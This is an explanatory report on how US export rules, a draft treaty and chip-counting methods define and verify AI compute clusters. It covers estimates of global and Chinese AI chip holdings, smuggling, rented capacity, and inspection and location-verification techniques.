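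Under the executive order, the link makes no difference because the machines are not in a single data centre. The 2,000 chips are also too few, as their combined 16-bit speed is only 2 per cent of the threshold. With 60 times as many chips at each site, the operator would have had 120,000 H100s in total, enough to exceed the threshold, but only 42,000 at its largest site, which is below it. It would therefore have had nothing to report, even if the three sites had trained one model together.

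The link also doesn't matter under the draft treaty, but for the opposite reason. The smallest site is more than 37 times the limit, so all three must be monitored whether or not they are linked. With a limit this low, the boundary affects only whether a few servers in different places count together. The low limit settles most disputes about linking, but it also covers a large number of small holders.

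Whether the sites are linked changes the outcome only under the November rule. Connecting the 600-chip site to one of the others would bring the pair to 20.6 million TPP. The counted total can therefore almost double without anyone buying or moving a chip, so an exporter's count could be correct on the day of the sale and wrong a week later. The rule also does not add up unlinked sites that serve the same customer, even though the Chinese company in the example has access to 31.6 million TPP whether or not the sites are linked.

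The older control may cover that case. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in the same group of countries. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says that this has always included chips in a foreign data centre if such an entity is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". The Chinese company rents every chip at all three sites, so it exceeds 50 per cent whether or not the sites are linked. If it rented only 300 chips at each site, it would not have more than half the compute at any of them, and the link would matter again. Its 900 chips would total 14.2 million TPP if the sites were linked, above the new rule's limit, while each site on its own would provide 4.7 million.

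Counting more chips makes a test based on size stricter, but it can make one based on shares more lenient. A company that rents 400 of 700 chips in a data centre has 57 per cent of the total. If the operator installs 200 more chips for other customers, the share falls to 44 per cent, although the company has as much computing power as before. Drawing the boundary of the data centre more widely can lower the share in the same way.

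A small difference in the H100's TPP score can determine whether a cluster near the limit exceeds it. National Law Review uses 15,832 TPP per chip, so 758 chips just exceed 12,000,000. At 15,824, the figure in the previous section, it takes 759 chips to exceed the limit. The difference between the two scores probably comes from rounding the chip's published 8-bit and 16-bit speeds.

### The March 2026 draft and its condition against linking

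A draft US rule from March 2026 had tiers at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, so the boundary of a cluster matters at each of those sizes. The three sites in the example are below the lowest threshold if counted separately, but above it if counted together. The draft rule also had a condition against linking chips. Without one, holders could divide a million chips into sites of 900, each below the lowest threshold, and then combine them.

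A condition against linking regulates the connection between installations. Each installation keeps its own count as long as it stays separate, and an operator who joins two of them breaks the terms of supply. Under a rule that adds linked sites together, the operator may join them and then recalculate the total. The condition can be easier to enforce because the regulator has to show only that a forbidden connection exists, not how much computing power passed through it.

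It still requires a definition, because every data centre needs a connection to the outside, and the text would have to distinguish an ordinary internet line from a forbidden link, by speed or by purpose. Somebody would also have to keep checking for forbidden links, since an operator could add one years after delivery. Because the tiers count chips without weighting them, an installation of 900 Rubins would be in the same tier as one of 900 H100s, despite having almost nine times the TPP by the lower training score.

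### What the exporter must know

The November rule applies when the exporter has "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A company that sells chips to a data centre in Johor may never meet the people who will use them. To show that it lacked knowledge, it must get information from the data centre about the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, the exporter is presumed to have known about a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. This moves the burden of proof from the government to the exporter and gives data centres a commercial reason to answer.

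The exporter has to find out whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS added this requirement to keep companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. It is broader than the test for whether a company counts towards the limit, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Suppose an investor in Shanghai owns a tenth of a Malaysian start-up and appoints one of its directors. The exporter will learn about the investor if it asks the right question, but it may not be able to tell whether the start-up's chips count. According to Holland & Knight, the rule appears to extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

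Computing power can count because of whom the customer works for, even if the customer has no tie to a listed country. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends the rule to a customer that trains AI models for a covered company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. The first case is straightforward, because all the chips on that job are used for the covered company. The count is much less clear when, for example, a firm in Singapore trains one model on 800 H100s and sells it to 50 clients, one of them Chinese. Counting all 800 chips gives 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit, while counting a fiftieth gives about a quarter of a million.

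The rule treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same rack. This could happen when a data centre that served local hospitals takes on a Chinese AI company as its main customer. The owner or operator must then get a licence, and WilmerHale note that this includes an operator who had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers must warn buyers about this in advance. Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions".

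Computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems" needs no licence if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The definition covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, such as software that chooses the next video on a social media site. It excludes anything that generates new content.

The same chips can do either kind of work, so neither the exporter nor a visiting inspector can tell from the hardware whether the exemption applies. Someone would have to keep checking what software the chips run, because an operator can replace it in minutes.

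Lawyers also describe the scope of the exemption differently. Holland & Knight write that it covers computing power provided exclusively for recommender systems, which suggests that the rest of a site is counted in the usual way. WilmerHale write that it applies when the data centre provides computing power only for such a system, which suggests that any other work cancels the exemption. Suppose the three sites are linked, with the two larger ones used only to recommend videos and the third used to train language models. On the first reading, only the third site counts, at 9.5 million TPP, and the operator needs no licence. On the second, all 2,000 chips count, for a total of 31.6 million TPP. BIS could clarify this by adding a sentence to the final rule.

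### The government's reasons and the objections

Before the rule, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent them in a neighbouring country. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote arrangements to get around existing restrictions. In the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls" and argues that models trained or run on rented chips could support weapons development, espionage and cyber-attacks. The rule exempts recommender systems on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat.

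This argument explains why the rule counts by customer. If the danger comes from who uses the chips, it doesn't matter who owns them or the building they are in. It also explains why "linked" includes digital links, since a customer who rents from a pool may not know or care where the chips are. The argument doesn't explain why the limit is 12,000,000 TPP. WilmerHale call that figure notably low and point out that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let each buyer have more than twice as much without a licence. But the older limit applied to a buyer's shipments in a year, while the new one applies to the computing power available to certain customers at any one time.

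The most serious legal objection is that BIS may lack the authority to regulate rented computing power. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who rents a chip receives only the results, not hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale add that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, and that the bill has not become law. BIS would answer that it is still regulating chips, because its rule covers their export and their transfer to a new use. That argument seems stronger for new shipments than for a chip that an operator imported lawfully years ago and has never moved.

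Lawyers also object to the claim that the 2023 control has always covered a data centre's main remote customer. BIS says companies that broke the control should report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster call the government's statements about past arrangements contestable. Whatever a court decides, operators could not have kept records for a 50 per cent test that nobody had told them about, so many will have trouble showing what share of their chips a given customer used in 2024.

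Other complaints are about drafting. The rule gives existing providers of "significant" computing power 90 days to get a licence but does not define "significant", although WilmerHale think BIS probably meant the 12,000,000 limit. They also point out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. So a Chinese company's access to 2,000 linked H100s needs a licence if the chips are in Malaysia but not if they are in Virginia, even though the company could do the same work with either.

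Supporters of tighter controls worry more about whether the rule will work. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, calls the rule a landmark but sees the recommender exemption as one of the main ways it could fail. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. Such platforms use recommender systems to choose videos, so a generous reading of the exemption could cover a large part of the computing power that the rule was written to control. ChinaTalk also expects some computing power to reach Chinese companies through intermediaries. The US government has confirmed that it is criminally investigating one company, Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

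ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power. In its model, every 10 percentage points of that rented supply that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's most advanced computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would mean a delay of more than five months if the relationship holds. About half of the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty over how much of the rented supply the rule will reach, which depends on its legal scope, how many licences BIS grants and how much computing power leaks through intermediaries. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has published no list of factors for deciding them. Even if everyone agreed on which sites were linked, the threshold's effect would still depend largely on how officials treated each case above it.

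## Estimating how many AI chips exist and who holds them

A limit on clusters reaches only the chips that officials know about. If a country declares 400,000 H100s and inspectors find every one, the declaration is accurate as far as it goes, but the country may own another 100,000. One way to test for that is to work out how many chips should exist and subtract the ones that somebody can account for:

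unaccounted remainder = chips produced − chips retired − chips traced to a holder

Suppose chipmakers have sold a million chips, owners have scrapped 40,000 and inspectors have traced 930,000. That leaves 30,000 unaccounted for. They may be in a secret cluster, in a warehouse or with small companies that inspectors did not survey. The sales figure may also have been 3 per cent too high, in which case the missing chips do not exist.

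### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used this kind of balance for decades. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of the plutonium or uranium that enters and leaves, and from time to time measures what is actually there. Inspectors audit the accounts and take measurements of their own. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

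material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the difference is almost never exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference and whether the amount is large enough to matter. The IAEA judges the size against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

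It can be impossible to show by accounting alone that no plutonium is missing from a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Enough plutonium for a bomb could be missing even if the accounts balanced within the expected error, so the IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and inspections.

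Chips ought to be easier to account for because they are separate objects, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor. Inspectors count those assemblies one by one and expect the count to match the records exactly. With a complete register of serial numbers, inspectors could identify a missing chip and its last known owner.

But no such register covers the world's AI chips. Analysts have to infer production and holdings from company accounts, and nobody visits every site to check the totals. The significant quantity also has no stable equivalent for AI, because the computing power needed to train a given model falls as algorithms improve, while the plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. And a customer can use a chip on another continent without holding it, whereas a bomb-maker must physically have the plutonium.

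### Twenty million of what?

Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU*, used data from Epoch AI to draw up something close to a world balance:

| | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The published figures are labelled "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The published figure for China, 1.12 million, also fits this reading. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made more chips than that in 2024 and 2025, about 1.25 million, but these are equivalent to only about 710,000 H100s.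 Adding the roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates China officially bought from Nvidia gives 1.11 million, almost exactly the published figure.

The mistake would matter in a treaty. In 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that China already had roughly 1 million H20s. With Huawei's output, the total is more than 2 million packages, so under a limit on packages, China's holdings would be about twice the figure in the table.

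To convert chips, Epoch divides each model's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. It has a different way of estimating the number of chips for each manufacturer. For Nvidia, it starts with the revenue that the company reports, divides it among chip models using what executives tell investors, and then divides by an estimated price:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

Epoch's revenue figures imply about $126 billion for the Hopper generation. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said the company sold 4 million outside China. For Blackwell, Epoch estimated 2.54 million packages by October 2025. Huang's figure was 6 million, but he was counting dies, so it is equivalent to 3 million packages. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the difference of 460,000 packages is about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, as much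 as Epoch attributes to all of China. Epoch's Hopper estimate of 4.3 million was higher than Huang's, which offsets about 300,000 of those H100-equivalents.

Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, are harder to count because Google doesn't publish sales figures. Epoch estimates what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, and divides by the price of each chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the price of the newest TPU at $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same money would buy 50 per cent more chips. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

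Amazon's disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips it had provided a rare test of these methods. Earlier, You and colleagues had estimated that two of Amazon's data-centre campuses held 1.3 million of the chips. They judged this to be about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon later disclosed a total of 1.4 million. If the count for the two campuses was right, they held more than 90 per cent of the chips, and the error was in the estimated share, which nobody could observe. Errors in Cold War estimates of divisions and their contents also often came from what could not be observed. Correcting the Trainium2 total removed the equivalent of more than 700,000 H100s from the estimate.

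Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The total should be more reliable than the estimates for individual chips, because an overestimate for one chip can cancel an underestimate for another. But errors with a common cause don't cancel. If Epoch assumed too high a price for every Nvidia model, it would undercount all of them.

The total also omits some chips and includes others that have been retired. Epoch tracks only the largest makers, and its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the rest. It doesn't subtract retired chips, which is reasonable while recent sales far outweigh old ones, but the error will grow once today's chips wear out. A count used for legal purposes would also need proof that a chip had been destroyed, or a holder could remove it from the count just by calling it retired.

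The 20.2 million figure appears to describe the end of 2025 and is already out of date. Epoch AI's earlier release, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the stock at more than 15 million. If the stock grew from 20.2 million at the rate Epoch measured by peak 8-bit speed, 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached about 45 million by the end of October 2026.

### What it means to trace a chip

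Epoch AI counted its 15.7 million "traced" chips mostly by dividing up sales among buyers, which doesn't show where any particular chip is. Nvidia tells investors that its five largest customers, which Epoch takes to be Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, bring in a little over half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts publish guesses at each company's share, and Epoch adjusts them to fit other evidence. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11 to about 13 per cent. This was sensible, because at 11 per cent Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was spending heavily on AI.

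Epoch's estimates differ from a nuclear balance mainly in that they are not compared with a separate measurement of the stock. Suppose Epoch overestimated Nvidia's sales by 10 per cent. Since it assigns most Nvidia chips by share, its figures for most owners would rise by 10 per cent, as would the remainder, and nothing would look wrong. Only an independent count, in which each owner reported its chips and someone checked the reports, could reveal the error.

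The 3.36 million is also not strictly unaccounted for, because Epoch's "other" category covers dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. Epoch's charts put Tesla there, although Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of this group and of the Chinese total, which would leave "on the order of a million". They show no calculation for that figure, so it is best treated as a rough guess.

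Some chips are also between owners, or owned but not running. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave, a large cloud company, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but that only about 781,000 were in operation because some were waiting for electrical power. Epoch doesn't assign an owner to the $21 billion of inventory that Nvidia held on the same date. Servers can also spend weeks or months with assemblers and shippers after Nvidia records the sale. A balance for a single day needs separate lines for storage and transit, or these chips will appear to be missing.

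Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is or who uses it. Epoch's survey of large data centres covers sites with about 15 per cent of the stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents, so most of the 15.7 million have a known owner but no location in that survey. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although it owned very few. A balance by owner counts those chips under Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies, so a rule that counts by customer would need a second balance, built from rental contracts.

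### Small errors and large clusters

A 1 per cent error in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 202,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for two clusters of 100,000, roughly the size at which one treaty proposal would ban further capacity. It is also enough for about 12,600 clusters of 16, the limit in the draft treaty.

| Error in the total | H100-equivalents | Clusters of 100,000 | Clusters of 16 |
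|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 0 | 1,262 |
| 1% | 202,000 | 2 | 12,625 |
| 5% | 1,010,000 | 10 | 63,125 |

Accuracy to within 1 per cent would be remarkable for estimates of this kind. Epoch's and Huang's figures for Hopper and Blackwell differed by about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 per cent of the world total, even after the differences for the two partly offset each other. Subtracting retirements and known holdings from production could rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents only if the combined error in all three were below 0.5 per cent of the world total. Ruling out a cluster of 16 would require an error below one part in a million.

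For high thresholds, it is still useful to compare the number of chips made with the number traced. The number of untraced chips is an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If investigators could trace all but 80,000 chips, with a small enough error, they could conclude that no hidden cluster of 100,000 existed. The largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller than the limit, because someone would have to gather the missing chips in one place. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. Few buyers can spend that much, and the purchase should leave traces in the accounts of the seller, the server maker and the bank.

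For low thresholds, even a very accurate total would help little, because it doesn't show how the chips are distributed. The 3.36 million chips in the "other" category could make 33 clusters of 100,000 or 210,000 clusters of 16. A buyer of 16 H100s would not stand out in Nvidia's accounts. A limit that low needs a register that tracks individual chips from the factory, as well as declarations from existing owners, since the register would miss chips made before it began.

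Estimating gets harder each year as the stock of chips grows. If the stock has reached 45 million, a 1 per cent error could hide 450,000 chips, more than twice as many as the same percentage error could at the end of 2025.

### Huawei's output

Estimates of China's supply begin with Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips. Epoch AI collected these figures for the company's production of Ascend chips in 2025:

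| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is a quarter of Epoch's. Epoch suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, leaving out those with dies from TSMC. Huawei reportedly bought two million or more dies from TSMC. The missing 600,000 chips would have needed 1.2 million if they were all 910Cs, which have two dies each. That makes Epoch's explanation possible but doesn't confirm it. The department could confirm it or rule it out by saying where the dies in its 200,000 chips came from.

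SemiAnalysis and Bernstein seem to disagree about the facts of Huawei's chip production. Their totals differ by only 13 per cent, but SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had largely switched to the 910C, which is more than twice as fast as the 910B. By Epoch's conversion, the SemiAnalysis figures come to about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to 390,000. Factory records, rather than a better definition, would close that gap. The same applies to estimates of 910B production in 2024, which most analysts put at 400,000 to 450,000 and the Financial Times put at 200,000.

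Forecasts for 2026 diverged even more. CNAS cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of 300,000 910Cs, based on the assumption that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit production. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS averaged the two to get the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. That average implies a moderate memory shortage, which neither forecaster predicted. Showing both forecasts would have made it clearer to readers that they should watch memory supply.

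Even a company's own figures need interpretation. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, reported growth rates that imply sales of about 39,000 chips in 2024. Epoch worked out that only about 25,000 were data-centre chips and that the rest were small processors for other devices. Counting all 39,000 as AI chips would therefore give a figure more than 50 per cent too high.

Adding a company to an estimate can also look like growth in the number of chips. An article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives Epoch's estimate for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 as 1.16 million H100-equivalents, rather than 1.12 million. Epoch's documentation now covers Cambricon, whose 2024 and 2025 chips are worth about 35,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Cambricon would explain most of the increase.

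### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's main figure for China covers only official purchases and excludes chips smuggled in breach of US export controls. Epoch estimates those separately, under "China (smuggled)", at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. Smugglers may therefore have brought more Nvidia computing power into China in those two years than the country has bought officially since 2022.

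An earlier study by Grunewald and Fist found that smugglers had shipped more than 100,000 chips to China in 2024. The two estimates are compatible because they cover different periods and use different units. The earlier study counts each A100 or H100 as one chip, while Epoch adds about 2.5 to its total for each smuggled Blackwell. The top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom. Changing the definitions would not narrow that range, because it reflects uncertainty about how many chips crossed the border.

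US criminal cases provide partial evidence of how many AI chips have been sent to China illegally. According to Epoch AI, a 2026 indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. At about $35,000 per chip, a typical price for an H100 in a complete server, that would be between 14,000 and 71,000 chips. Prosecutors include only what they believe they can prove about particular people, so adding up indictments gives something closer to a minimum than a total.

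Smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because Nvidia sold them to somebody and Epoch has already counted the sale. Epoch assumes that none came from the largest American buyers, so they would come out of the "other" category. Counting them as China's would raise its holdings from 1.12 million to between 1.4 and 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or from 6 per cent of the stock to between 7 and 13 per cent. The "other" category would shrink by the same amount, from 3.36 million to between 1.8 and 3.1 million. Up to half of the computing power attributed to small owners elsewhere could therefore be in China.

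Counting chips that have been ordered but not delivered can make an estimate too high. Just before the US government blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, the Institute for Progress reported that Chinese companies had about a million H20s and had ordered about 1.3 million more. Including those orders would have more than doubled the estimate of China's H20 stock.

### Rented chips and China's total supply

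Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Epoch assigns these to the cloud companies that own them, while ChinaTalk includes them in its estimates of China's supply. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated the rented share at more than a third, but by November it had used a new model to lower that estimate to about a fifth.

The rented share can fall even when Chinese companies rent more chips, either because the rest of the supply has grown or because the modeller now thinks it was larger all along. By ChinaTalk's count, capacity at sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents from January to October. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips suitable for training the most advanced models amount to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that were the whole rented pool, a share of one-third would imply a total supply of 3.6 million,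 and a share of one-fifth would imply 6 million. The difference of 2.4 million is more than twice what Epoch estimates Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

The supply count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips to H100-equivalents, as Epoch does, so units don't explain the difference between their totals. Part of the difference arises because Epoch leaves out rented and smuggled chips. The estimates are also dated almost a year apart. Any gap left after adjusting for these exclusions and the dates would be a disagreement about facts.

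A companion analysis, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, approaches the total from the other end. It estimates how much computing Chinese AI services and training require, then divides by the share of the installed fleet that is working at a given moment:

installed chips = computing power in use ÷ share of the fleet in use

The central assumption is that 20 per cent of the fleet is in use, with a range of 10 to 30 per cent. Changing this by one percentage point moves the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a central total of about 3.7 million. The same demand would imply about 7.4 million at 10 per cent and about 2.5 million at 30 per cent. The estimate therefore varies threefold depending on a figure that outsiders can't observe. The method is still a useful check on a count based on sales, because its errors have different causes.

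Cloud companies could replace much of this guesswork with records of who rents their chips, but they don't publish them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses public data and finds that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is a remainder, like the one in the chip balance. It is the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents owned by major US cloud providers minus what American AI developers rent, and nothing suggests that Chinese companies rent anything close to that limit.

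### The January 2026 export cap

The January 2026 rule's cap on exports to China and Macau, half of each product's US sales, depends on a sales figure that outsiders have to estimate. CNAS calculated what the cap would allow for the H200:

2,000,000 sold × 85% to US customers × 50% = 850,000

Both inputs are uncertain. Nvidia has never reported H200 sales separately from H100 sales, so CNAS took Epoch's estimate of 4.3 million Hoppers and judged from the H200's release date that about 2 million of them were H200s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and CNAS recalculated that share without China to get the 85 per cent. But that survey covered where large machines were in early 2025 and included many kinds of chip, whereas the rule counts shipments of one model.

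If Nvidia had sold 1.5 million H200s, 75 per cent of them to US customers, the cap would be about 560,000. If it had sold 2.5 million, 90 per cent of them to US customers, the cap would be 1,125,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to rely on either guess, because exporters give it their sales figures. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold, but it may be less sure where server makers sent the machines they built with them.

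The choice of products matters more than either input. Adding AMD's MI325X raises the CNAS total only slightly, to the equivalent of 890,000 H200s. If the government also approved the H100 and the other chips that the rule makes eligible, the total would be 2.3 million. These figures are upper limits on what the government might approve, not estimates of what China holds. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not shipped any H200s under the new licences by the end of its January 2026 quarter.

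## Checking what a declared site holds and what it has run

Estimates of the world's chips depend on sales figures and guesses about who bought what. Inspectors at a declared site have firmer evidence because they can compare the host's list of chips with the racks. They may also need to know what the chips have computed, since some thresholds apply to training rather than hardware. Counting chips takes little new technology once the host lets inspectors in, but most methods for checking past computation are still in development.

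### Registers and physical counts

A register of AI chips would list each chip's serial number, model, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose establishing where every chip is at one moment and monitoring the chips from then on. Inspectors could establish the initial locations by checking holders' declarations or by recording new chips as they leave the factory, though no international body does either today.

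A register would go out of date quickly. Hardware fails about every 30 minutes at a site with 100,000 chips, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. That makes about 1,440 failures in 30 days. Not every failure destroys a chip, but an inspector with a month-old list should expect some mismatches even if the holder is honest. The holder would have to report each replacement and say where the old chip went, much as the parties to New START reported each missile they loaded or removed.

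Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The cameras would show whether equipment leaves between visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security already inspects foreign data centres that hold exported American chips, and Nvidia plans its own visits after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

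### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. They can draw serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing, a single check finds no missing chip 99 per cent of the time. The probability that 300 checks all find none is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 95 per cent.

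| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Chips missing from a stock of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 10,000 |
| 5% | about 60 | 5,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 100 |

Detecting that a given share of chips is missing takes about the same number of checks at a large site as at a small one. But a threshold is an absolute quantity, and a fixed number of missing chips is a smaller share of a larger stock. To have the same chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are gone, inspectors need about 300 checks in a stock of 100,000 and about 3,000 in a stock of a million.

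Even if 300 checks find no gap, inspectors can only be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of the chips are missing. In a stock of a million, almost 10,000 chips could still be missing, more than 600 times the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty discussed earlier.

The formula assumes that each check is an independent draw, which isn't the case if inspectors choose whole racks instead of individual chips. If one whole rack in a hundred is missing, five randomly chosen racks have only a 5 per cent chance of including it, even though five racks of 72 hold 360 chips. Each check must also reliably detect gaps, because inspectors who mistake half of all empty or substituted packages for the real thing need about 600 checks instead of 300.

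If a holder has several sites, inspectors who visit two of them a week apart could count the same chips twice unless they compare serial numbers. Sampling from a declared list cannot find chips that were never on it, including those in undeclared clusters.

### Checking location from a distance

A chip could also prove roughly where it is without a visit from inspectors. A server at a known place sends it a signal, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres of cable away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Congestion and long cable routes can add delay, so a slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away.

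Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, a figure that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. That would usually be enough for an export control, which requires establishing that a chip sent to Malaysia is not in China. A rule based on the number of chips per building would need another method, because this one can't tell neighbouring data centres apart and might not even show which side of the Johor Strait a chip is on.

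The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so they expect location checks to need better protection against tampering, either in newly made chips or in a second processor added beside existing ones. The host, however, would not have to admit anyone to the site, and the chip would reveal only its general location.

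Nvidia already offers a tool with some of these functions, Fleet Intelligence, which has been generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as a program that runs on customers' servers and sends data about the hardware to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and Rubin hardware, it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this will help against possible smuggling.

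The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell packages that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by October 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, what the penalties for ignoring it will be, or how audits will establish location.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. It would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

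The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to release the final text and pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

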